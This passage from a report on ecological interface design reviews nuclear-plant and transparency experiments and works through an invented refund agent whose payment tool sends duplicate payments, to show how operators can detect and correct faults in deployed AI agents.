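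Each crew worked through six scenarios, two with each type of display. Plant procedures covered the disturbance in one scenario of each pair, while in the other the crew had to work out what to do without a procedure for it. Every scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes before the first alarm, followed by a mitigation phase that usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Experts had listed in advance what a good operator would do in each scenario, and a process expert watched the crew and scored each item from zero to three.

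| | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure available | Little difference between displays | Little difference between displays |
| No procedure | Ecological displays markedly better | Little difference between displays |

This is a three-way interaction, because the effect of the display depended on both the type of scenario and the phase. Lau and colleagues report *F*(2, 9) = 6.08, *p* = 0.02. *F* is the ratio of the variation explained by the interaction to the variation left over, and a ratio this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no interaction. The interaction accounted for 12% of the variation in performance. Averaged over all the scenarios and phases, the type of display made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.41).

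Theory predicted that ecological displays would help with both detection and mitigation, but the researchers found a benefit in detection and not in mitigation. They offer two explanations. Much of mitigation is carrying out a plan operators already have, which is rule-based work even when the problem is new. The controls were also the same for all three types of display, because the designers had not developed an ecological way of taking action. The second explanation is a reason to test better controls before concluding that ecological displays can't help with mitigation.

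The Halden result supports using ecological displays mainly to help operators recognize that something is wrong. It provides no evidence that the same displays help operators choose or carry out a remedy.

#### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The Halden team analyzed it separately and found a similar pattern. Operators had better awareness with ecological displays than with traditional ones, but only in scenarios that the plant's designers had not planned for, where operators could not rely on procedures. The team recommended adding task-based displays for work that follows procedures, which is consistent with Jamieson's result.

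Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, was more cautious. Kwok measured awareness in three ways, including operators' self-ratings, and found it moderate to good with the ecological displays and comparable to awareness with the traditional ones. Kwok expected awareness with the ecological displays to improve with more training. Both accounts can be right, since a benefit in some scenarios may hardly show in an overall comparison. However, they do not independently confirm the performance result, because they come from the same program and its six crews.

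### How much weight the Halden result can bear

Six crews are enough to detect only large and consistent effects. If the displays were equally good, the probability that all six crews would do better with the same display is about 3%. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one is about 22%, so most researchers would not treat such a split as evidence of a difference. The lack of a clear benefit in mitigation therefore does not show that the ecological and traditional displays were equally good.

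The positive result also needs caution. Lau and colleagues had predicted that the advantage would be greatest in scenarios without procedures, but had not singled out the detection phase. Their analysis tested seven effects, and if seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 30%. However, the analysis also found that the display's effect differed between the two phases (*p* < 0.01), and the method is meant to help operators notice unanticipated events. The result is probably real, but the experiment should be repeated with more crews.

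The treatment of workload is harder to assess. Operators rated how difficult each phase had been, and the researchers used these ratings as a covariate, statistically removing the part of performance associated with workload. They did this to separate how well a display supports problem solving from how busy the scenario is. But one of the five questions asked about ambiguous displays and missing information, and another about how much information the operator had to collect. A good display should improve the answers to both, and the researchers report that operators did find the workload better with the ecological and advanced displays than with the traditional ones.

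Adjusting for workload can hide part of a display's benefit if the display improves performance partly by making the work easier. If a display raises an operator's score from 60 to 70 and half of that gain comes from easier work, the adjusted gain might be only five points. Workload and performance were only modestly correlated (0.31), so the adjustment may not have changed much. Still, the published test compares displays as if they had produced the same workload, while a plant manager choosing a display would want to know its whole effect.

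Limited training probably put the ecological displays at a disadvantage. The crews had six hours of training on the first day and an hour's refresher on the second, while the traditional displays reproduced panels from their own plant. Vicente and Rasmussen had intended the method for thoroughly trained operators who use a display every day. The crews still did better at detection with the ecological displays, which is a point in the method's favor, and longer practice might also have produced a benefit in mitigation. However, the displays' novelty could have helped detection by making operators pay more attention during that short phase.

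### Criticism and slow adoption

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the information and how much from the graphics. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ham and Yoon that tested the content of an ecological display on students in a nuclear plant simulator. That study did not fully test the method, which typically also uses special graphics. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente list it among the studies that favored ecological displays, which suggests that the information is useful even in a plainer form. Their own second experiment shows that people rely on the graphics once they have learned them, but the researchers did not test a display that gave the mass and energy balances as plain numbers. This matters for AI agents because a designer can easily put "authorized: $300, committed: $450" on a screen, but many of an agent's other constraints have no obvious graphical form.

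The method also gives designers little help with drawing the shapes. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007), in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, describe its visual principles as "quite abstract and sometimes difficult to apply" and propose a more structured procedure. The box and diagonal for DURESS came from two equations, but the equations did not determine how to draw them. Two designers could start with the same analysis and produce displays of very different quality, so an experiment would test their skill as well as the method.

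McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed the applications of ecological interface design published since 1992 and found that designers had used the framework in different ways, which makes it risky to combine the results of different studies. *Ecological Interface Design* (2019) reviews more than thirty years of work and summarizes experiments, but it is not a neutral assessment, because one of its stated objectives is to illustrate the method's value. Many of the experiments also come from people close to the method, such as Vicente, who took part in much of the DURESS research and helped design the combined petrochemical display.

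Other design methods may be better for some parts of the job. In a doctoral thesis on submarine control rooms, Fay found that ecological design improved on contemporary displays. In a comparison of two new interfaces, each did best in the areas closest to its design method. Fay suggested that combining ecological design with user-centered design, which starts from the people who will use a system, might work better than either alone.

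The nuclear industry has been slow to adopt ecological displays. In *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, Lau and Jamieson warned that a shortage of realistic studies might hold the method back in conservative or heavily regulated industries, at a time when many nuclear plants were modernizing their control rooms. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008), the journal account of the Halden experiment, still listed the lack of validation as an obstacle. The cost of the analysis and of retraining operators may matter as much. A utility with licensed crews and approved procedures would need a good reason to change its displays, and it is hard to estimate the financial value of a benefit in the minutes before the first alarm.

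Realistic studies remain small, partly because licensed operators are scarce and their time is expensive. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) recruited one process expert and six operators to test an ecological interface for nuclear plants. Companies that deploy AI agents could run much larger experiments, because they can record real runs, insert faults and show the same run to hundreds of people on different displays.

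## A work domain analysis of a deployed AI agent

An analyst has to decide what to model before anyone can design an ecological display for an AI agent. For an agent that pays refunds, the analyst could model the refund work (the orders, the returned goods and the money), the agent itself (its goals, plans and tools), or both. This choice largely determines which faults an operator can see, because the display shows only what the analyst modeled.

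### Modeling the work, the automation or both

The original method gives little help with this choice. Vicente's definition of a work domain excludes the human operator and all automation, as Amelink (2010) notes in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology. Amelink found this unrealistic for vehicles. Someone designing a cruise control, for example, takes the computer that automatically controls fuel injection as a given part of the car. Amelink therefore counts such "fixed" automation as part of the work domain and leaves out only the automation still to be designed. By this rule, the work domain for refunds includes the payment company's software, because the people who build and supervise the agent cannot change it. It excludes the operator and the agent, since the agent is the automation being designed.

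An analyst can then give the automation a hierarchy of its own. In *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007) built one abstraction hierarchy for a camera and another for the automatic systems that control it. They compared the result with a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps a person or machine takes from noticing something to acting on it. The ladder showed how automatic actions alternated with the photographer's. The hierarchy showed which parts of the automation controlled the camera and what purposes they served, and Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that users need this information too. That is reasonable for a camera, whose automatic exposure follows rules a photographer can learn, but an AI model has no comparable rules to put in the second hierarchy.

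Zhang and Lintern (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, use a single hierarchy instead, a strategy they credit to Li and Burns (2017), who applied it to automated trading. Li and Burns drew a base hierarchy of the market without any trading software, then shaded its functions for each scenario to show whether a person or the software carried them out. In one scenario, software prepared a batch of orders and the trader decided what to trade, so the trader kept every function at the top two levels. In another, an algorithm bought and sold by itself within milliseconds, taking over the pursuit of profit while the trader remained responsible for obeying the law.

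Li and Burns thought separate hierarchies work better when operators have to diagnose or repair the automation, and a layered hierarchy works better when the division of work varies. Diagnosing and repairing an AI agent is mainly the developer's job, and the division of work changes often, for example when a company lets its agent approve small credits that staff used to approve. This suggests starting an operator's display from a layered model of the work, and giving developers a model of the agent as well. However, the advice comes from a modeling exercise. Li and Burns could not directly observe professional traders and did not test a display.

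Zhang and Lintern's driving study began with manual driving and then reassigned functions to the automation in partly and highly automated cars. This layering revealed a weakness that the driver and the automation share. Heavy snow hides the lane markings from both the driver and the car's sensors, and may also leave ice on the road. The driver then has to take over a car that handles differently, after a while without feeling how it responds. Similarly, if a refund agent and its operator both depend on the same order database, an outage would leave the operator unable to check the agent just when it is more likely to be wrong.

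Zhang and Lintern also mapped six accidents onto their models. In all four that involved partly automated cars, the sensors failed to detect a collision risk and the driver was not paying attention. The accidents fit the models, but this is a weak test because the researchers did the mapping themselves and already knew what had happened. An analyst might not have found the same weaknesses beforehand.

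### Nested problems and the ant on the beach

An agent's work contains small control problems inside larger ones. The SmartUAV system, for example, controls several small drones from a laptop, and Amelink drew a separate hierarchy for each of its control problems, from keeping one aircraft in the air to completing a joint mission. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) arranges such problems by time. Stabilizing an aircraft takes seconds, following a path takes minutes, and managing a whole flight takes hours. As automation takes over the faster problems, the operator's display can show only the slower ones.

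For the refund agent, sending a payment request takes seconds, settling a claim takes minutes, and keeping refunds in line with returns takes hours. The operator normally works on the last of these, but must be able to inspect a single payment after noticing a problem. Van Paassen and colleagues report that ecological displays for vehicles had generally covered only one time span. Designers still had to work out how to combine several.

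Amelink also gives a reason to think that operators can manage without a model of the agent's internals. Amelink borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach, where the ant's path looks complicated because the surface of the beach is complicated. An observer who can see the beach and knows where the ant is going can understand its path without knowing anything about its nervous system. Amelink argues that people can likewise understand and predict automation if they can see the constraints it works within, and proposes that the operator and the automation should use the same representation of these constraints.

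This reasoning assumes that the automation works properly, as Amelink acknowledges, and the thesis does not test it in an experiment. This is a serious limitation, because operators are most needed when an agent is not working properly. A work domain analysis cannot explain why a malfunctioning agent behaves as it does, but it does let an operator see that the agent has gone outside the domain's boundaries, which may be enough to decide to intervene.

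### A model of the agent alone

*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) takes the opposite approach and applies ecological interface design to the agent itself. Its hierarchy has four levels: the user's intent, the agent's planning, the tools it uses, and the execution of code and movement of data. The display would replace a "processing" bar with a live map of how the agent has divided its goal into subgoals. At certain checkpoints, the agent would have to present these subgoals for a person to approve. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

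Such a map could reveal a misunderstanding early, for example if the agent took "refund the damaged orders" to mean every order in a damaged shipment. But its second level now holds the agent's plan instead of criteria for judging the work. The plan may be sensible even when the work goes wrong, and the map has nothing independent to compare the plan with.

Many existing interfaces have the same limitation. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) identifies "visible thoughts, plans, and actions" as a design pattern in current agent systems. All three describe the agent, so an operator who sees only these has to infer the state of the orders and the money from what the agent has written about them.

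### A constructed example: an agent that pays refunds

The company, agent and figures in this example are invented. An online shop uses an agent to read refund claims, check that each claim qualifies, pay the customer and send a confirmation. Warehouse staff record returned goods, and customer service staff approve credits for items that customers do not have to send back. The analysis covers the orders, returns, credits and payment service, but not the customers or their banks.

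The table fills the five levels. Its last column follows Li and Burns in showing who handles the items at each level.

| Level | Contents | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Return the money customers are owed, within consumer law and company policy | Managers set it and the operator answers for it |
| Abstract function | Money paid matches money owed; no order gets back more than its customer paid; customers wait no more than three days | The agent works within these limits and the operator watches them |
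| Generalized function | Recording returns, approving credits, deciding refunds, paying, notifying customers | Staff do the first two and the agent does the rest |
| Physical function | An order database, a warehouse scanner, an email system, and a payment service that can reverse a payment for 24 hours | Fixed automation |
| Physical form | Order and transaction numbers, amounts, times and accounts | The software records them |

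The lowest level usually covers the location and appearance of equipment, which matter little when the equipment is somebody else's server. Here it covers individual records instead, because a person has to find them to inspect or reverse a payment.

The second level provides the most important quantity on the display. Let *R* be the money that the payment service has paid out, and *J* the part of it that a returned item or an approved credit justifies. Then

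gap = *R* − *J*,

and the gap should be zero. In one hour, the agent pays 230 refunds averaging $80, a total of $18,400. Returned goods and approved credits justify $16,000, so the gap is $2,400.

Thirty of the 230 payments are duplicates. The agent's payment tool resends a request if it gets no response within ten seconds, and the payment service was slow that hour. In these 30 cases, the service had already accepted the first request when the second arrived, and it paid both. An operator reading the log would find no error messages. Every step is logged as "successful," which is accurate because the service did carry out each request.

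Unlike the heated tank's water balance, which follows from conservation of mass, the refund balance is a rule that the company wants to hold. An agent can break it by paying money that nobody is owed. A gap means either that the agent has broken the rule or that somebody's records are late or wrong.

Late records produce small gaps even when nothing is wrong, so the operator needs to know their usual size. Suppose they rarely exceed $400. The duplicates arrive every two minutes on average, so they alone would bring the gap to $400 in about ten minutes, after five wrong payments. An operator who checks only an hourly total would find out after about 30 wrong payments.

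The designer also has to match payments to orders one by one, because totals can hide the fault. Suppose staff had approved another 30 refunds of $80 that the agent had not yet paid. The total approved and the total paid would both be $18,400, although 30 customers had been refunded twice and another 30 had received nothing.

### From the gap to the faulty payments

The operator now has to find which part of the work is causing the gap. The next level down lists each function with its count and value for the hour.

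| Function | Cases | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns recorded and credits approved | 200 | $16,000 |
| Refunds decided by the agent | 200 | $16,000 |
| Payments made | 230 | $18,400 |
| Customers notified | 200 | $16,000 |

The first two rows match, so the agent has not been approving refunds it shouldn't. The figures differ at the payment row, and selecting it shows 170 orders with one payment and 30 with two identical payments a few seconds apart.

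The operator should pause payments before examining those orders, since each minute of delay costs another $40 on average. Pausing only payments is better than stopping the agent, because the agent can keep reading claims, checking returns and deciding refunds, which then wait in a queue. Customers get their money later, but still well within the three-day limit, and nobody has to reconstruct half-finished work.

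This intervention requires a control for each function. If the only control is a button that stops the whole agent, the operator can see where the fault is but cannot intervene there. The Halden researchers suspected that unchanged controls had limited their ecological displays in a similar way.

The operator then reverses the second payment on each of the 30 orders, which returns $2,400 and brings the gap back to zero. Reversing both payments would leave 30 customers without the refunds they are owed. The operator should make the reversals with the payment service's own controls, because the agent's payment tool might repeat those requests too and take money from customers twice. The operator should also keep the agent's payments paused until the developer has fixed the tool or set a limit of one refund per claim.

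Pilots and mechanics divide the work similarly. When equipment fails in flight, according to van Paassen and colleagues, pilots usually reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, manage what remains and find a suitable place to land. They leave further diagnosis and repair to mechanics. The refund operator likewise needs to know that the payment function is producing duplicates and which ones to reverse, but not why the tool sends requests twice.

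There is some evidence that showing the links between levels helps people supervise automation. In *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017), 16 participants monitored automated advice on keeping aircraft apart and intervened when they thought it necessary. The display took aircraft positions from radar but calculated the zones of possible conflict from data the aircraft broadcast. If the two sources disagreed, a zone no longer lined up with its aircraft, and the advice could be wrong. In a complex traffic scenario, participants detected and diagnosed faults significantly better when the display made the links between zones and aircraft explicit.

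However, the explicit links also seemed to encourage participants to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault. Operators of a refund agent might likewise pause payments too readily once they can trace every discrepancy. A needless five-minute pause would do little harm here, but it could be expensive for an agent that trades shares. Designers should measure unnecessary interventions as well as missed faults.

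### What the developer needs instead

The developer has to explain the second request. At least three causes would produce the same 30 duplicates, and each needs a different repair. The payment tool might resend requests after a timeout, as it does here. The agent might call the tool again because it did not see a confirmation, or two copies of the agent might be working through the same queue.

The contents of the requests, known as payloads, help distinguish these causes. If two requests are identical, including their internal call number, the tool probably repeated a single call from the agent. If the call numbers differ, either the agent called twice or two copies were running. A record of when each request timed out and when the service answered would show whether the duplicates coincide with slow answers. The developer also needs to know which versions of the model, instructions and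 payment tool were running, because an update may have introduced the fault.

Finally, the developer needs a way to reproduce the fault, such as a test copy of the payment service that waits 15 seconds before answering. If duplicates appear only with the delay, the developer has good evidence of the cause. The developer could then fix the fault by giving each refund its own reference number, so that the service recognizes a repeated request and pays only once. Debugging tools can make this work easier, but few of the details they record would have helped the operator.

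The table sorts the signals in the example by level and adds one from outside the hierarchy, the agent's own reasoning.

| Level | Signal | Use to the operator | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Customers overpaid or still waiting | Shows how urgent it is to step in | Shows how serious the fault is |
| Abstract function | A gap of $2,400 between money paid and money justified | Reveals a problem although no step has failed | Provides a test that the repaired agent must pass |
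| Generalized function | 200 refunds decided but 230 payments made | Shows which function to pause | Narrows the search to the payment step |
| Physical function | A payment service that is slow but can reverse payments for 24 hours | Shows what remedy is available and for how long | Suggests that slow answers may be involved |
| Physical form | Transaction numbers of the 30 duplicates | Identifies the payments to reverse | Provides cases to examine |
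| Physical form | Payloads, timeouts and versions | Little or none | Separates causes that need different repairs |
| Outside the hierarchy | The agent's reasoning about each refund | Looks normal during this fault | Helps show whether the agent chose to pay again |

### What the balance would miss

An alarm for duplicate payments would have caught this fault with much less analysis, and the shop should have one. The balance is useful because it also covers faults that nobody wrote an alarm for. If the agent refunded whole orders when customers had returned one item, or paid an amount in pounds that was meant to be in dollars, no payment would be a duplicate, but the gap would still grow.

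Other faults leave the balance at zero. The agent could send the right amount for an order to the wrong person's account. A customer could return a box of stones, and a warehouse worker could record it as a laptop. The balance does not measure whose account received the money or what was in the box, which makes these errors like the dirt in the heated tank.

The balance is also useful only to the extent that its two sides are independent. In this example, people record the returns and approve the credits. If the company later lets the agent approve credits, a mistaken approval will raise *J* and *R* by the same amount, and the gap will stay at zero. The balance will then show only that the agent pays what it has approved. The layered model shows this problem at the design stage, because its shading would mark the agent as handling both approval and payment. A sensible response would be to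 have staff keep approving larger credits, or to have somebody check a sample.

Another drawback of watching totals, such as the refund balance, is that the operator will miss many individual payments. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem among stock traders who went from making trades to monitoring automated ones. They could not keep up in real time, so they monitored at a higher level of abstraction and missed more of the trades that went through in the meantime. Missing individual payments is acceptable if an error in a single payment is small and the company has another way to catch it, such as customers' complaints, but not if one payment could be $50,000.

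### Work without a balance

Refunds suit work domain analysis unusually well because the company already counts the money and the goods. Some other jobs have similar balances, though research and writing do not. An agent that moves customer records to a new database should end with as many records as it started with, and one that books hotel rooms should not book more than the travelers need.

An analyst can still fill the hierarchy for an agent that writes a report on the heat pump market to help a manufacturer decide whether to build a factory. The purpose is to inform the decision. The functions include searching, reading, calculating and drafting, and below them are the search engine, the documents and the draft. The criteria, at the second level, are that the sources should support the claims, the report should cover what the manufacturer needs to know, and the agent should stay within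 its budget. Zhang and Lintern used the same kind of criteria at this level in the driving study, where they were safety, productivity and efficiency.

Only the budget works like the refund balance. The display could also show that 38 of the report's 40 factual claims have a citation, but a citation doesn't prove that the source supports the claim. If a source gives sales growth as 4% and the agent writes 40%, every count on the display is still correct, and someone has to compare the report with the source to find the error.

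In the refund example, one subtraction covers all 230 payments, but here the operator has to check the 40 claims one by one. If four are wrong and the operator has time to check five at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong claim is about 43%. The operator would have to check 17 claims to raise it to 90%, and even then might not find all four.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes software engineering as something of an exception among agents' tasks, because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Software tests do part of what a balance does, although they reveal only the faults they exercise. For programming, Simkute and colleagues suggest ecological displays that show how an AI system's code would affect the rest of a program and let people move between an outline and the detailed code. These displays would help someone understand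 the work, but understanding code takes longer than noticing a gap.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that might substitute for a balance where none exists. It lists the requirements of a task and the assumptions behind the result, each with a short explanation and links to the relevant images, text or code. For the heat pump report, one line might state the requirement "use sales figures from the last two years" and link to the table the agent used. The operator could check that line in seconds. But the list covers only what a person or model included, so unlike a conservation law, it may not help during events nobody foresaw.

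The method can still help with such work by separating the steps people can undo from those they cannot. A wrong figure in a draft does no harm until someone relies on it, so the operator has more time than in the refund example and can often wait for the agent to finish. People cannot undo publishing the report, emailing it to the manufacturer or buying an expensive data set. Since there is no balance to watch, the operator's display should focus on these steps, and the agent should wait for approval before taking them.

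## Whether operators should see the agent's inner workings

The refund display in the previous section showed the operator figures about orders, returns and money, but nothing about the agent's reasoning. Many interfaces for AI agents show the agent's thoughts and plans instead. Psychologists and engineers have tested such displays on people who supervise nuclear plants, ships and drones. The displays have helped with simple automation and with advice that a person can accept or reject. But when an agent ran a whole simulated nuclear plant, displays of its activity did not help the crews, and they noticed fewer problems.

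### Two meanings of transparency

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls "seeing-through" and "seeing-into." Someone using a remote-controlled robot arm wants to feel as though they are handling objects directly, and the arm is transparent in the seeing-through sense if it responds so naturally that they forget about it. Automation is transparent in the seeing-into sense if people can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

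"Transparency" can mean seeing through the automation, which requires designers to hide it, or seeing into it, which requires them to expose it. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a 2020 report from Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe suggest calling the second sense "apparency" to avoid confusion. The term has not caught on, and researchers who study operators usually use "transparency" to mean seeing into the automation.

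The most influential guide to what a transparent display should contain is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model has three levels of information, one for each part of situation awareness, from what is happening now to what will happen next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the levels. The messages in the last column are invented.

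| Level | What the display shows | Example for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, current state and planned actions | Paying $80 on order 2041, then emailing the customer |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | The warehouse recorded the return yesterday, within the 30-day limit |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | The customer should have the money in two days; 5% chance that the bank rejects the payment |

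Experimenters usually add the levels one at a time, so that a level 3 display also contains the first two.

### The case for showing inner workings

Boyce and colleagues use the example of a soldier whose squad travels with a small unmanned vehicle. The vehicle's display indicates that mortar fire recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge protects another route. The soldier has to decide quickly whether to rely on this information. They argue that this takes an appropriate level of trust, which depends on knowing how well the vehicle performs, how it works and what it is for. Soldiers who don't trust the vehicle may see it as extra work that doesn't improve performance.

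Transparency could also help operators notice that an agent is working from bad information. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defense research organization, describes a robot that combines satellite images with ground sensor data to locate emergency zones. If the ground sensors are compromised, an operator who sees only the robot's conclusions has no reason to doubt them, but one who knows that the robot uses those sensors can take over.

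The broadest argument for transparency starts from the problem that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice trouble and intervene effectively. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum, and it is much like Bainbridge's ironies. A company could keep its operators more involved by automating less, but it would lose some of the benefit of automation. Transparency could keep operators informed without that loss, a possibility van de Merwe and colleagues call a "free lunch." A NASA presentation similarly argues that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and that transparency reduces the problems by supporting situation awareness.

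These arguments are plausible, but each assumes that operators will read the extra information, understand it and still have enough attention left for their work.

### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this in three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The experiments compared ways of showing the automation, whereas the Halden display study described earlier, in which Jamieson also took part, compared ways of showing the plant.

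The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components. A controller keeps a temperature or pressure at its target, an interlock blocks dangerous actions, and an automatic program switches a group of components on or off in sequence. If a pump stops, an operator may not know whether it has broken down or an automatic device has stopped it. The transparent displays marked automatic activity next to the relevant component. Crews also had dedicated displays for examining controllers and programs in detail, and spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

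In the third experiment, in 2009, an agent carried out the plant's procedures. It took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring along the way (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*). The operators had to help when something failed. Without transparency, they had only the plant's readings to work from. Transparency added two displays showing the agent's past, current and upcoming actions, its position in the sequence and any alerts.

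| Measure | Component automation (first two experiments) | Agent running procedures (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No change in the first, better in the second | No change |
| Workload | Lower | No change |
| Responding to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the goals of the scenario | Better | No change |

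The third result is the most relevant to AI agents, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to them. The reason for the difference is harder to establish, because the third experiment changed much more than the kind of automation.

Skraaning and colleagues think the transparent displays overloaded the operators and distracted them from their main tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because the operators did not rate their workload any higher. They may have spent less time looking at the plant without feeling busier, which would explain why they detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often.

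The position of the information may therefore matter as much as its content. In the first two experiments, an operator looking at a pump could see what the automation was doing to it, but in the third, the operator had to look away from the plant to find out about the agent. An experiment could test this by showing the agent's activity on the plant displays. If detection recovered, designers could keep the information and move it there.

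The operators were also unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant, and the researchers varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity in the same experiment. These factors could easily hide a modest benefit, but they explain worse detection less convincingly.

The operators may also have had little need for transparency. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They identified 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. If the operators were already following the plant well enough, there was no lost awareness for the agent displays to restore, and the displays could still compete for their attention.

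The benefits in the first two experiments look more secure, though the improvement in situation awareness is based on a questionnaire in which operators rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe another study in which this questionnaire showed no benefit from transparency but a different measure did, and they suggest that the questionnaire may reflect people's confidence in their awareness. Confidence alone would not explain the faster responses or better detection.

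### Evidence from other kinds of supervision

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and sorted them by what the participants had to do. In six, people judged an agent's proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission. Transparency generally helped them judge more accurately and did not add to their workload. In five, people supervised automation and took over when necessary. The results were moderately positive, with Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment as the main exception. In the other six, people only watched, for instance from inside a self-driving car, so few of these experiments measured performance. Their results showed no clear pattern.

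The review counts results without combining them statistically because the studies reported their data too differently. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. An agent's operator often does two of the three jobs, approving some actions in advance and supervising the rest, so the favorable results on proposals may apply to only part of the operator's work.

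*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, provides better evidence about professionals. In the experiment, 34 ship navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

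More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. In complex traffic, it also compensated for their poorer understanding of the situation. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn against adding transparency carelessly where time is short. A ship on the open sea may have several minutes before it must turn, but a ship in a narrow channel may have less time, so the delay matters more there.

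The interface probably benefited from careful preparation. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that contains this experiment, researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then developed the displays in workshops with five. The experiment therefore tested reasoning that designers had selected for navigators, unlike an agent's raw reasoning text.

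### Why people still accept wrong advice

An operator who judges proposals can err by rejecting a good one or accepting a bad one. Experiments from around 2024 suggest that transparency mainly reduces the first kind of error.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, an automated aid recommended one of two unmanned vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, students saw only how the aid had weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw graphs of how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, including the effects of rain and other conditions.

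The graphs made the aid's mistakes visible. If the aid had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph. With the graphs, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

The paper still reports a gain in accuracy, and the measure it uses shows how both can be true. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, is

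*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that people receive 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones:

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 75 (*H* = 80%) | 66 of 75 (*H* = 88%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 25 (*F* = 40%) | 10 of 25 (*F* = 40%) |
| Right decisions in all | 75 | 81 |
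| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.09 | 1.43 |

Sensitivity rises by almost a third, although people accept just as much wrong advice as before. The benefit depends on the costs. In the first section's example, checking a $300 invoice costs $5 and a wrong payment loses the full amount. At those costs, six fewer needless checks would save $30, but the ten wrong payments would still cost $3,000.

The students' bias toward agreeing with the aid grew when they could see more of its reasoning. The paper lists earlier experiments with similar results, including one in which transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice. It also discusses a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice only when they expected low reliability, perhaps because those who expected high reliability did not examine the explanation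 closely. This is discouraging for operators of AI agents, since a company will normally deploy an agent only if it is usually right.

Telling people how confident the aid was did not solve the problem. Half the students saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. An older experiment found that confidence information helped pilots, but its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. Advice with a 60% chance of being right is still more likely to be right than wrong, so lower confidence alone is not a reason to reject it.

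The wider evidence is more favorable to transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which covered both normal operation and failures of automation and found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed. It also found that transparency made people depend more on automation. This is useful if the automation is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, but not if the operator's main job is to catch rare and serious mistakes.

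### Doubts about the transparency model

Skraaning and colleagues examined the experiments behind the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model and judged it premature to call the model verified or validated. Verification here means checking that displays built from the model contain what it prescribes. They found that designers had placed the same kind of information at different levels, even within the laboratory that created the model. Whether a prediction fails or succeeds, the result may therefore reflect the particular display more than the model. They also wanted experiments to compare the transparent displays with a control condition.

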